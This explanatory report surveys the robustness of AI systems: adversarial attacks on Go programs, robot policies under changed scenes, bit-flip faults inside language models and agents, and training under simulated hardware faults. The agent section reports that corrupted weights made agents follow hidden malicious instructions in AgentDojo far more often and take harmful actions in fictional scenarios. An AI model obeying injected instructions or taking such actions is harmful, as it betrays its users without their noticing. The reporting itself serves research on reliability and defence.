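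Go should have been an easy case for robustness. The program was already superhuman, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a player doesn't have to become weaker to become robust. The failures therefore support the view that robustness is hard, though the evidence is limited. KataGo's developers devoted well under 1% of its games to the problem, and Tseng and colleagues think training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might still work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so these win rates may not hold for current programs.

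### Robots and ordinary changes of scene

Household robots meet small disturbances in everyday use, such as when someone bumps the camera, draws the curtains or moves a bowl. Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into arm movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket, and the best models now succeed almost every time.

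*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated these tasks with seven kinds of change. A different group tested newer models with the same changes in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026). The table shows success rates in percent for two models from each study.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT (2025 test) | UniVLA (2025 test) | π0.5 (2026 test) | GR00T-N1.7 (2026 test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
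| Unchanged | 97 | 95 | 97 | 98 |
| Camera position | 56 | 2 | 71 | 64 |
| Arm's starting pose | 32 | 46 | 75 | 38 |
| Wording of the instruction | 80 | 70 | 86 | 84 |
| Lighting | 89 | 69 | 97 | 95 |
| Background | 93 | 81 | 96 | 94 |
| Image noise | 76 | 21 | 87 | 84 |
| Layout of objects | 74 | 32 | 86 | 75 |

Scores on unchanged tasks don't show how much the models differ when the tasks are changed. In the 2026 study, all six models scored within 1.6 percentage points of each other on unchanged tasks, but their averages under changes other than wording ranged from about 71% to 85%.

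Only some of the changes that Fei and colleagues called modest were small. They moved the camera up to twice as far away or swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, and a robot that fails after a 75-degree swing isn't necessarily brittle. But they also left the camera in place and turned it by only 2 to 10 degrees. These small turns halved the success rate of one model described in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), from 91.1% in ordinary trials to 45.7%.

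Part of the weakness comes from memorised positions. Several models still performed well when Fei and colleagues added distracting objects to the scene, but did much worse when the team moved the object that the robot had to pick up. An extra camera on the robot's wrist helped when the team changed the main camera, which overlooks the scene. In the first set of tests, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of trials with these changes, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. The wrist camera acted as a redundant sensor, although its view is too different to replace the main one fully.

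Varied training data also helps, but more with some changes than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the robot started in an unfamiliar pose.

How developers use the varied data also matters. In the camera study, simply adding pictures from other viewpoints to the training data raised success under camera changes from 16.8% to 74.7%, but lowered success on ordinary tasks from 91.1% to 78.7%. The researchers then showed the model the same moment from two viewpoints and penalised it for choosing different actions. It reached 87.2% under camera changes and 94.2% on ordinary tasks. At least in this study, the lower success on ordinary tasks was a result of the training method.

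*ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports a best overall LIBERO-Plus score of 87.8%, compared with 69.6% for the best existing model in Fei and colleagues' comparison a year earlier. The new system succeeded in 96.2% of trials with altered starting poses, where most models in 2025 failed more than half the time, but in only 60.9% of trials with camera changes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes another model, w²VLA, whose score dropped by less than two points under changes in lighting, background or noise, but fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. Developers reported both results for their own systems, and all these scores come from simulation.

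Tests on physical robots are much smaller. In *Juno* (2026), a real arm succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with a new tablecloth and differently coloured objects. It succeeded in 14 of 20 after the researchers also raised the work surface by 10 centimetres, and in the same number when they then replaced the cube with a grape. These results suggest graceful degradation only weakly, because 15 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

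### Several changes at once

A real kitchen may have a bumped camera, dim light and a rearranged counter on the same evening. If a robot is tested on six changes, one at a time, and succeeds 90% of the time with each, it should pass all six tests about 53% of the time if the failures are independent. If the same difficult tasks cause all the failures, it should pass all six 90% of the time. Both figures are for separate tests, so it is still uncertain how the robot would perform with all six changes at once.

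Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, gave six models the same 400 starting situations, first with each change alone and then with all the changes combined, at three levels of severity. Sometimes a model succeeded under every single change but failed under the combination. Such cases made up 75% of one model's failures under mild combined changes. In other cases, a model that had failed under one change succeeded when the others were added. In the most affected condition, 34.5% of the situations fit one of these two patterns. Because the two can cancel out in the average, many outcomes may have changed even when the success rate matches the prediction.

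Even when only one thing changes, the overall success rate can hide such shifts. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), which uses longer household tasks, the mildest change in lighting reduced the number of successes from 59 to 58 out of 80, but seven successes became failures and six failures became successes. Some of this may be chance, since many robot models don't act identically every time. Still, a nearly unchanged average doesn't help someone who relies on the robot for one of the seven tasks that began to fail.

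### The same instruction in other words

The 2025 models seemed to handle reworded instructions fairly well, but Fei and colleagues suspected that some were hardly using the instructions, so they left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks, and clearly worse only on the group with the longest tasks. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm often still went for the original object. Rewording doesn't affect a model that doesn't use its instructions, so a high score on reworded instructions is weak evidence that a model follows them.

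Newer models differ widely in how well they handle reworded instructions. When Wang, Rao and colleagues tested six models on a separate set of paraphrases, the success rates spread over 31 percentage points. Rewording did not reduce w²VLA's performance in its LIBERO-Plus test. It has a separate planner that interprets the instruction first, so differences in wording never reach the part that moves the arm.

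Language models that answer questions need both kinds of test. Rewording or reformatting a question shouldn't change the answer, but a small edit that alters the meaning should. A benchmark that asks each question in only one form can't show whether a model knows the answer or depends on the phrasing. The robot scores are a poor guide to how current chat models would do, because a robot can often guess its task from the camera picture, while a chat model answering a written question has only the words.

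## One corrupted number inside a language model

A language model can fail on an ordinary question if one of its numbers changes. The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes each token from billions of numbers called weights. The weights sit in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. Stray particles, ageing circuits and unstable voltages occasionally flip a bit in that memory or during a calculation. Engineers call this a soft error if it leaves the chip undamaged.

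Soft errors are too rare to wait for, so researchers flip bits on purpose, which is called fault injection. This method shows what happens after a fault, but not how often faults occur.

### Why the position of the bit matters

Many models store their weights in a format called bf16, which has 16 bits per number. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent E between 0 and 255, and seven give a fraction F between 0 and 127. Apart from a few reserved codes, the value is

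± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128).

A weight of 2⁻⁷, or about 0.0078, has E = 120 (01111000 in binary) and F = 0. The table shows how flipping some single bits changes the weight.

| Flipped bit | New weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.00787 | 0.8% larger |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.0117 | 50% larger |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0156 | Twice as large |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About 4 × 10⁻²² | Practically zero |
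| Highest exponent bit | 2¹²¹, about 2.7 × 10³⁶ | Larger by a factor of 2¹²⁸ |
| Sign bit | −0.0078 | Same size, opposite sign |

Only one of the 16 possible flips produces a huge number. Nearly all weights in a language model are smaller than 1, so their highest exponent bit is 0, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. Four other flips shrink the weight to 1/256 of its size or less, so it acts almost like a missing connection, a fault that McClelland and colleagues' toy network tolerated.

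Developers like bf16 because it covers the same wide range as the standard 32-bit format in half the space, but that range also makes the flip so damaging. An older 16-bit format, float16, has only five exponent bits, so the same flip turns 2⁻⁷ into only 512. Weights stored as 8-bit integers are safer still, because no flip can take them outside the integers' limited range.

Huang, Di and Li (2026) compared how well models recover from bit flips in each format in *Not All Errors Are Equal*. Models recovered best with integers, followed by float16, the 32-bit format and bf16. The 32-bit format probably does better than bf16 because a random flip has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting its highest exponent bit, compared with 1 in 16 for bf16.

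The highest exponent bit also stood out in other experiments. While a model reads a text, it stores intermediate results in the KV cache, and servers can share parts of this cache among requests that begin with the same words. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes 2,400 trials that each flipped one bit in the cached bf16 values of Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. The answers stayed close in meaning to the normal ones unless the flip hit the highest exponent bit.

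In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the instructions a GPU executes while running a model. For most bit positions in the 32-bit numbers, a flip silently changed the output in about 1% of runs or fewer, but for the highest exponent bit the rate reached 24% in some models. One such flip turned a number of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

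### Super weights and oversized activations

The damage also depends on where in the network the number is. Large language models don't always divide the work as evenly as the toy network did. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting a single weight to zero can destroy a model's ability to write text.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Removing one of these "super weights" raised perplexity about a thousandfold and reduced accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing.

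Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary of the same research, explains why one weight can matter so much. The super weight usually sits in an early layer, where it produces one exceptionally large activation. Later layers pass this activation on almost unchanged, whatever the prompt, and it makes common filler words such as "the" less likely. Without the super weight, filler words become more likely and meaningful words less likely. Llama-7B has only one super weight, and removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger, hardly affects the model.

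The result has held up for the models where Yu and colleagues found super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set one to six of the published weights to zero in each of five models, and perplexity rose at least several hundredfold in all of them. Setting one weight to zero in Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy on four-choice science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about chance level.

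In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues removed two of the largest weights and saw no effect. They conclude that not every language model depends on super weights. But the original method finds super weights by the activations they produce, not by their size, so the five models may have super weights that this test missed.

A random flip in a model with 7 billion weights has only a one in 7 billion chance of hitting a particular weight. An oversized activation is a bigger target because it is multiplied by thousands of weights and magnifies an error in any of them. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measured such activations in OPT-125M, a small language model. Activations pass from one layer to the next as a long list, and each position in the list is called a channel. In one layer, channel 706 reached about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and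 0.2. If a flip changes a weight by 0.1, the result shifts by up to about 0.6 when that weight multiplies channel 706, but by no more than about 0.02 when it multiplies most neighbouring channels.

Liu and Chen stored the model's weights as 8-bit integers and flipped about 0.03% of the bits at random. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of 500 trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. The researchers traced some of these collapses and found that a single flip could cause one, even though integer weights limit the size of any error. All the flips they found that did this were in weights attached to channel 706, which made the channel a single point of failure.

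Larger models also usually tolerated the flips but occasionally collapsed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same share of flips amounts to more than 15 million wrong bits, but perplexity exceeded 100 in only 3.4% of 1,000 trials. These flips were all random, and someone who could choose which bits to flip could do far more harm with far fewer flips.

### Which faults matter and which disappear

Huang and colleagues flipped one bit at a time, in either a stored weight or an activation, in three models with about 4 to 9 billion weights, made by Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google. They tested the models on thirteen tasks, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, and repeated each kind of fault ten times per question.

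Most of the flips did no harm. Averaged over the three models, the worst combination of task and fault lowered accuracy by only about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 on programming. For comparison, the models scored between about 32% and 54% on unaltered programming problems.

The harm a fault did depended heavily on when it occurred. A model reads the whole prompt, then generates its response one token at a time. On multiple-choice questions, the first token largely determines the answer. A wrong activation while the model was producing that token lowered average accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 83.7% to 79.5%, while the same kind of fault at a later token had no effect.

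For longer answers, wrong weights did more harm than wrong activations because the weights stayed wrong for longer. Some tokens also mattered much more than others. For most steps in one mathematics problem, a fault left accuracy near 100%, but for two steps it lowered accuracy by up to 10%. Huang and colleagues suspect that these two steps produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as numbers in a calculation.

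The most fragile component was the "down projection", a step in each layer that compresses a long list of activations into a shorter one. Huang and colleagues think that compression concentrates an error, while steps that lengthen the list dilute it. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found the down projection especially sensitive in one of their two models, but they attribute this to the normalisation that follows it, which rescales a whole list of activations to a standard size. If a list has 1,000 activations of size 1 and an error turns one of them into 10,000, the typical size, calculated as the square root of the average square, rises from 1 to about 316. Normalisation divides every activation by that number, which shrinks the 999 correct ones to about 0.003 each.

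Normalisation therefore limits how large a number can get, which the toy network could not do. But one large enough error can nearly erase all the correct numbers beside it. The explanations based on compression and normalisation may both be right, since the down projection performs the compression and comes before the normalisation. Yu and colleagues also found the super weights in the down projection.

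The studies differ on which layers are most sensitive to faults. Huang and colleagues found that the last three or four layers were, presumably because few layers remain to correct the error. Xie and colleagues found the early layers more sensitive, and Chai and colleagues found that the pattern depended on the model. Each team injected different faults, so an engineer who wants to protect only certain layers would have to test their own model.

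A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups called experts and selects a few of them for each token. A wrong weight has no effect when its expert isn't selected, and Huang and colleagues found such a model more resistant to wrong weights than a similar conventional one. But a fault in the small component that selects the experts can be severe. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal, so some of these models may have weak points similar to super weights.

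A GPU also performs calculations unrelated to language, such as working out where in memory to find the next number. A bit flip there often produces an invalid address and crashes the program. The crash interrupts the service, but it makes the failure visible. Counting both crashes and silently changed outputs, Chai and colleagues found that one fault disturbed 21.7% of runs on average, and eight faults disturbed 85.6%. If each fault acted independently, eight faults would disturb 1 − 0.783⁸, or about 86%, of runs. Each new fault apparently had about the same chance of disturbing a run, regardless of how many came before it.

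Chai and colleagues note that conventional programs also mask most single flips, so random soft errors are weak evidence that learned systems are unusually brittle. The silent outcomes are more worrying because a reader may be unable to notice them. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) reports that such faults can cause hallucinations, made-up statements presented as fact.

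### Agents with a corrupted weight

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a calendar or a banking program, reads the result and decides what to do next. During this loop, the agent may notice a mistake or act on it.

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested this in 6,814 runs, over 4,300 of which had a fault. For each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight. The weight stayed wrong for the whole run, while the tools worked normally.

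The researchers flipped two bits because modern GPU memory can repair a single flipped bit. The memory stores extra check bits along with the data, and each single flip disturbs them in a different way, so the hardware can identify the flipped bit and flip it back. It can't repair two flips in the same protected block this way. Many of these error-correcting codes can still detect two flips, and then the machine can stop and reload the weights. The experiment shows what happens if the model keeps running with the fault.

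The average loss was small. On HomeBench, a set of smart-home commands, Qwen3.6-27B gave exactly the right response 75.6% of the time without faults and 71.4% with them. On AgentDojo, which gives agents longer office and banking tasks, the model's success rate fell from 56.0% to 52.3%, while Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 51.0% to 57.0%. A random fault is unlikely to improve a model, so differences of a few points on AgentDojo may be mostly chance.

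Average output length changed much more. It rose 51% on HomeBench, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens per run, and 38% across all three sets of tasks. Nearly all of the increase came from a few runs in which the model repeated a single token until it reached its length limit, which Rubey and colleagues call a token storm. Token storms occurred in 11.3% of Qwen3.6's AgentDojo runs, but in only 1.3% and 4.8% of the other two models' runs. A storm wastes computing time but is easy to detect.

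Agents never recovered from a token storm, partly because the AgentDojo test ends a run when the model produces no valid action. In practice, a supervising program could restart the agent, but the corrupted weight might well cause another storm until someone reloads the model.

Agents recovered from some malformed tool calls, which are requests that the tool can't process. The two Qwen models still completed the task in about a quarter of the runs with such an error, compared with 3.3% for IBM's Granite4.1-30B. Sometimes the agent noticed that nothing had changed and tried again, and sometimes it checked its request against the tool's description and corrected the format. A test that stopped at the first wrong output would have counted these recovered runs as failures.

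In the most troubling runs, the agent wrote fluently and made valid tool calls, but misread a number, changed a transaction without a reason or reported a problem to the wrong person. Checking the format of a call can't catch such errors. Rubey and colleagues give examples but don't report how often these silent failures occur, so it is unclear how much of the loss in accuracy comes from them.

They also tested whether faults make agents more dangerous. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, and on average faults barely changed how often the agents followed them. The rate for Qwen3.6 went from 32.7% to 32.5%. But when the researchers repeated all the AgentDojo tasks with one fault that had led to a successful attack, the rate rose from 31% to 43%. In the tasks set in an office chat program, it rose from 57% to 92%. The agent still did its ordinary work as well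 as before, so its user would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

In another test, agents faced fictional situations where they could take a harmful action. Faults raised the share of harmful actions from 33.3% to 42.2% for Qwen3.6, but lowered it from 5.6% to 3.4% for Qwen3.8 and from 5.6% to 4.5% for Granite. The fault-free rates are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests they come from few runs. These figures don't show that faults generally make agents more or less harmful. The single replayed fault is better evidence of danger, because the researchers tested the same corrupted weight on many tasks.

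### What protection costs

A standard code can correct single flips in memory with only 12.5% more space. For every 64 bits of data, it uses seven check bits to locate one wrong bit and an eighth to detect a second. This protects stored numbers but not calculations, and Huang and colleagues point out that not every GPU, or every part of one, has full protection.

Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers, and checksums can catch errors in the results. Suppose a layer multiplies the activations (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a table of weights with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The results are (19, 22) and (43, 50), and their columns add up to 62 and 72. Adding the activations first gives (4, 6), and multiplying these totals by the same weights also gives 62 and 72. If a flipped bit turns the 50 into 178, the sums no longer match, and the computer can repeat the calculation.

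This version of the check can't detect a weight that was already wrong, because both calculations would use it. Engineers can catch such errors by storing sums of the weights in advance. Repeated mismatches can also reveal a chip with a lasting defect that could spoil a training run.

Huang and colleagues saved effort by checking only the steps that do not lengthen the list of activations. These steps make up about 31% of the multiplication work, but checking them prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from faults. Xie and colleagues designed circuits to perform the checks, which added 1.42% to a chip's area and 1.79% to its power use. Their system repeats a calculation only when the size and number of errors are likely to affect the output. It reduced the rise in perplexity under heavy faults from 18.54 to 0.29.

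An even simpler check is to produce the first token twice and compare the results. Huang and colleagues found that this caught 82% of the harmful faults and made users wait 3.4% longer for the first token. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the KV cache, which both attempts used. This is a common-cause failure, as when aircraft computers that share a power supply fail together.

Some protections do more harm than good. Huang and colleagues also tried switching the down projection to 8-bit integers. On one set of science questions, this raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.0% when there was a fault, but lowered it from 85.2% to 84.4% when there wasn't. The change would raise overall accuracy only if faults affected more than about 39% of the answers, which no working service would tolerate. Checksums don't reduce accuracy, but whether they are worth the overhead depends on how often faults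 get past memory correction.

Liu and Chen reduced the damage a fault can do by spreading out the oversized activations. Their method combines channels in pairs, so that activations of 6 and 0 become two activations of about 4.2 (6/√2). After nine rounds of pairing, the 6 is spread over 512 channels and contributes about 0.27 to each. The developer adjusts the weights in advance to match, so the layer's output stays the same apart from rounding. Unlike training a model to tolerate faults, this method requires no retraining.

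With this protection, perplexity never exceeded 100 in 1,000 trials on each of four models. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded 100 in 3.4% of trials. The other three models did so in at most 0.2% of trials, so the change in their failure rates could be chance. The worst perplexity fell sharply in all four. The method added less than 0.6% to storage, but reading a prompt took 5% to 14% longer and producing each further token took up to 10% longer. It protects only the main tables of weights, not the normalisation steps or the scale factors that convert the stored integers back into weights.

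## Language models trained on simulated faulty hardware

Checksums and spread-out activations protect an already trained model. Developers can also train a model under the faults it will encounter in use, so that it learns to work despite them. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang tried this on small language models in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, a preprint from October 2026.

The aim was to save energy. The energy needed to switch a logic gate grows with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage would cut the energy to a quarter. But gates make mistakes at low voltage, so commercial chips run at higher voltages.

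### Turning wrong numbers into missing ones

The experiment simulates a chip that detects its own arithmetic errors but doesn't correct them. The chip multiplies pairs of numbers, adds up the products and checks the running total after every four products. If the check fails, it discards those four products and continues from the previous total.

The check compares remainders. For example, 17 × 23 = 391. Dividing 17 and 23 by 7 leaves remainders of 3 and 2, which multiply to 6, and dividing 391 by 7 also leaves 6. If a flipped bit turns 391 into 399, the remainder becomes 0, which exposes the error. McCourt and colleagues estimate that carrying a three-bit remainder through 12-bit arithmetic adds only a few percent to the circuit, while correcting the errors could take more resources than the arithmetic itself.

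Detection makes the faults much milder. On this chip, even a flipped exponent bit would remove only four products. McClelland and colleagues' toy network already tolerated missing connections, so the experiment tests whether large networks can learn to tolerate frequent, random losses.

McCourt and colleagues simulated the discarded products by setting each block of four numbers to zero with probability p. They trained models of sixteen sizes, from 7.9 million to 930 million weights, at seventeen values of p between 0 and 0.2. The zeroed blocks changed with every sequence of text, so no model could adapt to one fixed set of defects. The faults affected only the main multiplications, which account for more than 99% of the arithmetic in large models.

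### Effective capacity

A model's loss is its prediction error on text kept out of training. To measure what faults cost, McCourt and colleagues asked how large a fault-free model would need to be to reach the same loss. They call this size η. If N is the actual number of weights and D the number of training tokens, η is the solution of

L(0, η, D) = L(p, N, D).

The ratio η/N is the effective capacity, the useful share of the model. If a model with 400 million weights performs as well under faults as a fault-free model with 240 million, its effective capacity is 60%.

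In ordinary models, the part of the loss that depends on size falls roughly as a power of N, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The line bent downwards for models trained with faults, so they improved faster at large sizes than the usual formula allows. McCourt and colleagues added a term for the bend. With unlimited training data, their formula becomes

ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²,

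where n is the natural logarithm of N divided by 40 million, and the three constants depend on the fault rate. Effective capacity falls at first because of the c₁ term, then recovers as the c₂ term takes over.

With the invented values c₀ = 0.5, c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.05, a model with 40 million weights has an effective capacity of 61%. Effective capacity falls to 50% at about 300 million weights and returns to 61% at about 2.2 billion. Beyond about 12 billion it would exceed 100%, which would mean that faults improve the model, so the formula can't hold at every size. McCourt and colleagues include another term for what happens in very large models, but its effect was too small to measure in their own models.

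### Copies or codes

The simplest protection is to keep several copies of everything. If each copy has a 0.1 probability of disappearing, a system needs five copies of each value to keep the chance of losing any of 1,000 values at about 1%. For a billion values, it needs eleven copies of each. The useful share of the storage drops from a fifth to an eleventh, and it approaches zero as the system grows.

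An efficient error-correcting code instead stores combinations of many values, so that the surviving combinations determine the missing values. Coding theorists call a code "good" if it corrects a fixed rate of errors while the ratio of data to total storage stays above some fixed level, however much data it protects. When a tenth of the stored symbols disappear, that ratio can in theory approach 90%.

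McCourt and colleagues argue that effective capacity would fall steadily towards zero if their models relied on copies. It recovers instead, so they think the models learned something like a good code. But the calculation with copies assumes that every value must survive, and a language model can work with some missing. A fixed number of copies might then be enough at every size. That would explain a constant effective capacity but not a rising one, so the recovery needs another explanation. The models could have learned a good code, or large models may have more spare room to absorb faults. McCourt and colleagues have not yet identified a code inside the networks, but they have published the weights for others to examine.

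### Models that never met a fault in training

McCourt and colleagues also trained a 50-million-weight model many times, varying the amount of data by up to a hundredfold. On fault-free hardware, more data normally makes a language model better. When models trained without faults were run with faults, extra data helped less, and past a certain fault rate it made them worse.

The faults made the models too uncertain. For example, a model that gives two possible tokens scores of 2 and 0 chooses the first with a probability of 88%. Halving both scores reduces this to 73%, and doubling them restores it. But the faults also scrambled the scores relative to each other, which no rescaling can repair. This scrambling grew rapidly as soon as faults appeared, though models trained with faults lost almost no capacity to it until the fault rate in use exceeded the rate in training.

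Both groups had the same design, so this weakness comes from training on fault-free hardware, which is normal in research.

Longer training also increases the harm from a different disturbance, rounding a trained model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found that the damage grew with the number of training tokens per weight, and that more data eventually made the rounded model worse. They suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so disturbing them does more harm. McCourt and colleagues suspect that super weights and similar outsized features are the cause. The problem could be considerable in commercial models, since Kumar and colleagues estimate that Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, a hundred times the number usually recommended for getting the best model from a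 given amount of computing.

### The price and the untested parts

Models trained with faults need more data to reach the same result, and the multiple grows with the amount of data because loss falls more slowly under faults. If the exponent relating loss to data were 10% smaller than in fault-free training, every tenfold increase in the data used for fault training would raise the multiple by about 26%. Fault training also doesn't help someone who wants to use an existing model as it is. *ESupNNet* (2026) notes this drawback for image networks, along with the energy that fault training uses and a possible loss of accuracy when there are no faults.

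The recovery in effective capacity partly depends on extrapolation. Models at the ten smaller sizes were trained on up to 320 tokens per weight, but those at the six larger sizes, all above 110 million weights, were trained on at most 20. McCourt and colleagues used their fitted formula to estimate how the models would perform with unlimited data. They report that the recovery also appears without their formula for size, but only after they subtract the fitted effect of limited data.

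A bigger uncertainty is whether faults raise the lowest loss a model could reach at any size. Even the largest models were too far from this floor to show whether they do, so McCourt and colleagues assumed the same floor at every fault rate. If faults do raise it, a fault-free model of some finite size will match the best that any faulty model can achieve. Then η stops growing as N increases, and effective capacity falls towards zero. McCourt and colleagues conjecture instead, but haven't proved, that below some threshold fault rate, effective capacity stays above a fixed positive level at any model size. They call this property formal fault tolerance.

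The researchers would like to test models of about 100 billion weights, which they estimate would take around 100 million GPU-hours, about 2,500 times what they used. They have not shown that a real chip's faults would be as well-behaved as the simulated ones, or that skills such as programming survive as well as average performance at predicting web text.

### Earlier methods that train under disturbance

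The best-known technique related to fault training is dropout, introduced in 2012, which switches off a random share of a network's activations at each training step. It was meant mainly to prevent overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones. Developers normally switch dropout off once training ends. McCourt and colleagues' faults are closer to DropConnect, which removes random connections instead of activations (*Dynamic DropConnect*, 2025). The important difference from dropout is that their faults remain when the trained model is used.

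Dropout has largely disappeared from the training of large language models, which usually see each text only once and so overfit little. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) compared models of up to 1.4 billion weights trained with and without dropout. Those trained without it performed better. One method of editing stored facts also worked better on them, though a second method showed no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. If so, developers gave up some redundancy for better scores when they stopped using it.

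Researchers working on analog chips have a more direct reason to train with disturbances. These chips represent numbers as physical quantities such as electric charge, which saves energy but makes every calculation slightly noisy. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, retrained several types of neural network using a realistic simulation of such a chip. *Analog Foundation Models* extended the approach to the language models Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B. Under analog noise, the retrained models performed about as well as comparison models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

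Retraining may not always be necessary. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a method that came very close to these results on Phi-3-mini and within 2.7 percentage points of them on Llama-3.2-1B. In tests on other models, most of its benefit came from rotations, the same general technique Liu and Chen used to spread out oversized activations.

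Developers who plan to store weights with few bits can round them during training as well, so that the network adapts. Kumar and colleagues found that such a model behaves like a smaller one, with an effective size of

N × (1 − e^(−P/γ)),

where P is the number of bits per weight and γ is a fitted constant. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses the same idea of effective size for models of up to 3.9 billion weights. In Kumar and colleagues' formula, a given number of bits costs the same share of the model at every size. The fall and recovery that McCourt and colleagues report would therefore be a peculiarity of random faults, or of the way they fitted their data.

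In robotics, the disturbances are changes to a simulated world. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a controller entirely in simulation. They varied the simulated conditions at random, and a program widened the variation as training went on. This greatly improved the controller's performance on a real hand, which was able to solve the cube.

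### Does tolerance carry over?

A network that tolerates one disturbance often cannot tolerate another that looks similar. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, 2018) found that image networks trained on a particular distortion beat people on that distortion but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not help with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) adds that even networks trained on several other distortions could not cope with uniform noise.

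A network trained to tolerate one pattern of hardware faults may not tolerate others. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) flipped bits in the 8-bit weights of a small image classifier. Training on one fixed pattern, with 2.5% of the bits flipped, gave an error rate of 7.4% on that pattern but 61.6% on random patterns that flipped the same share of bits. Another network trained this way apparently came to depend on the faults. Its error rate rose from 7.9% to 14.1% when most of the flips were removed, leaving 1% of the bits flipped, even though it had trained with all the remaining flips.

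Training on new random flips each time worked much better. The resulting network had error rates of about 9% with real fault patterns measured on two chips. On one of those chips, the faults lined up in columns, unlike anything in the network's training. McCourt and colleagues also changed their faults constantly, which may be why their models tolerated any fault rate up to the one used in training.

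Limiting the size of the weights during training gave most of the protection in Stutz and colleagues' experiment. With 1% of the bits flipped, the classifier's error rate was 32.1%. Limiting the weights reduced it to 8.9%, and adding random bit flips during training reduced it further to 7.4%. A network with only small weights has to combine many of them to give a confident answer, so each one matters less. To test this explanation, they trained networks with a target of only 90% confidence, which reduces the need to combine so many weights. In one comparison, this raised the error rate under faults from 13.1% to 29.4%.

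No general theory explains when training with one kind of disturbance protects a model against another. *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (2026) observes that most methods target particular hardware effects and reveal little about when training can compensate. Some protection does transfer, since the models in *Analog Foundation Models* also worked on low-precision digital chips, but analog and low-precision digital hardware both make many small errors. McCourt and colleagues trained their models only with missing products, so the models were never exposed to an undetected bit flip that makes one number enormous.

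## Training runs that continue on wrong results

McCourt and colleagues added simulated faults to training, but real faults also occur in the GPUs that train commercial models. A large run can use more than 10,000 GPUs for months, so even rare defects turn up. Some defects stop the run, which is expensive but obvious, while others feed wrong numbers into the model as training continues.

### Lockstep and checkpoints

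In a common arrangement, many groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model. In each round of training, called a step, every group processes a different share of the next batch of text and computes a gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the error on that share. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same adjustment to every copy.

No group can begin the next step until the average is ready, so one failed GPU stops all the others. A wrong number also affects every group. If one of 1,000 groups sends 1,000,000 for a gradient value that should be about 0.001, the average is about 1,000, and every copy of the model uses it.

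Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run, make crashes easy to recover from. Engineers remove the broken machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the lost steps. The developer loses time and electricity, but nobody else is waiting for the next step.

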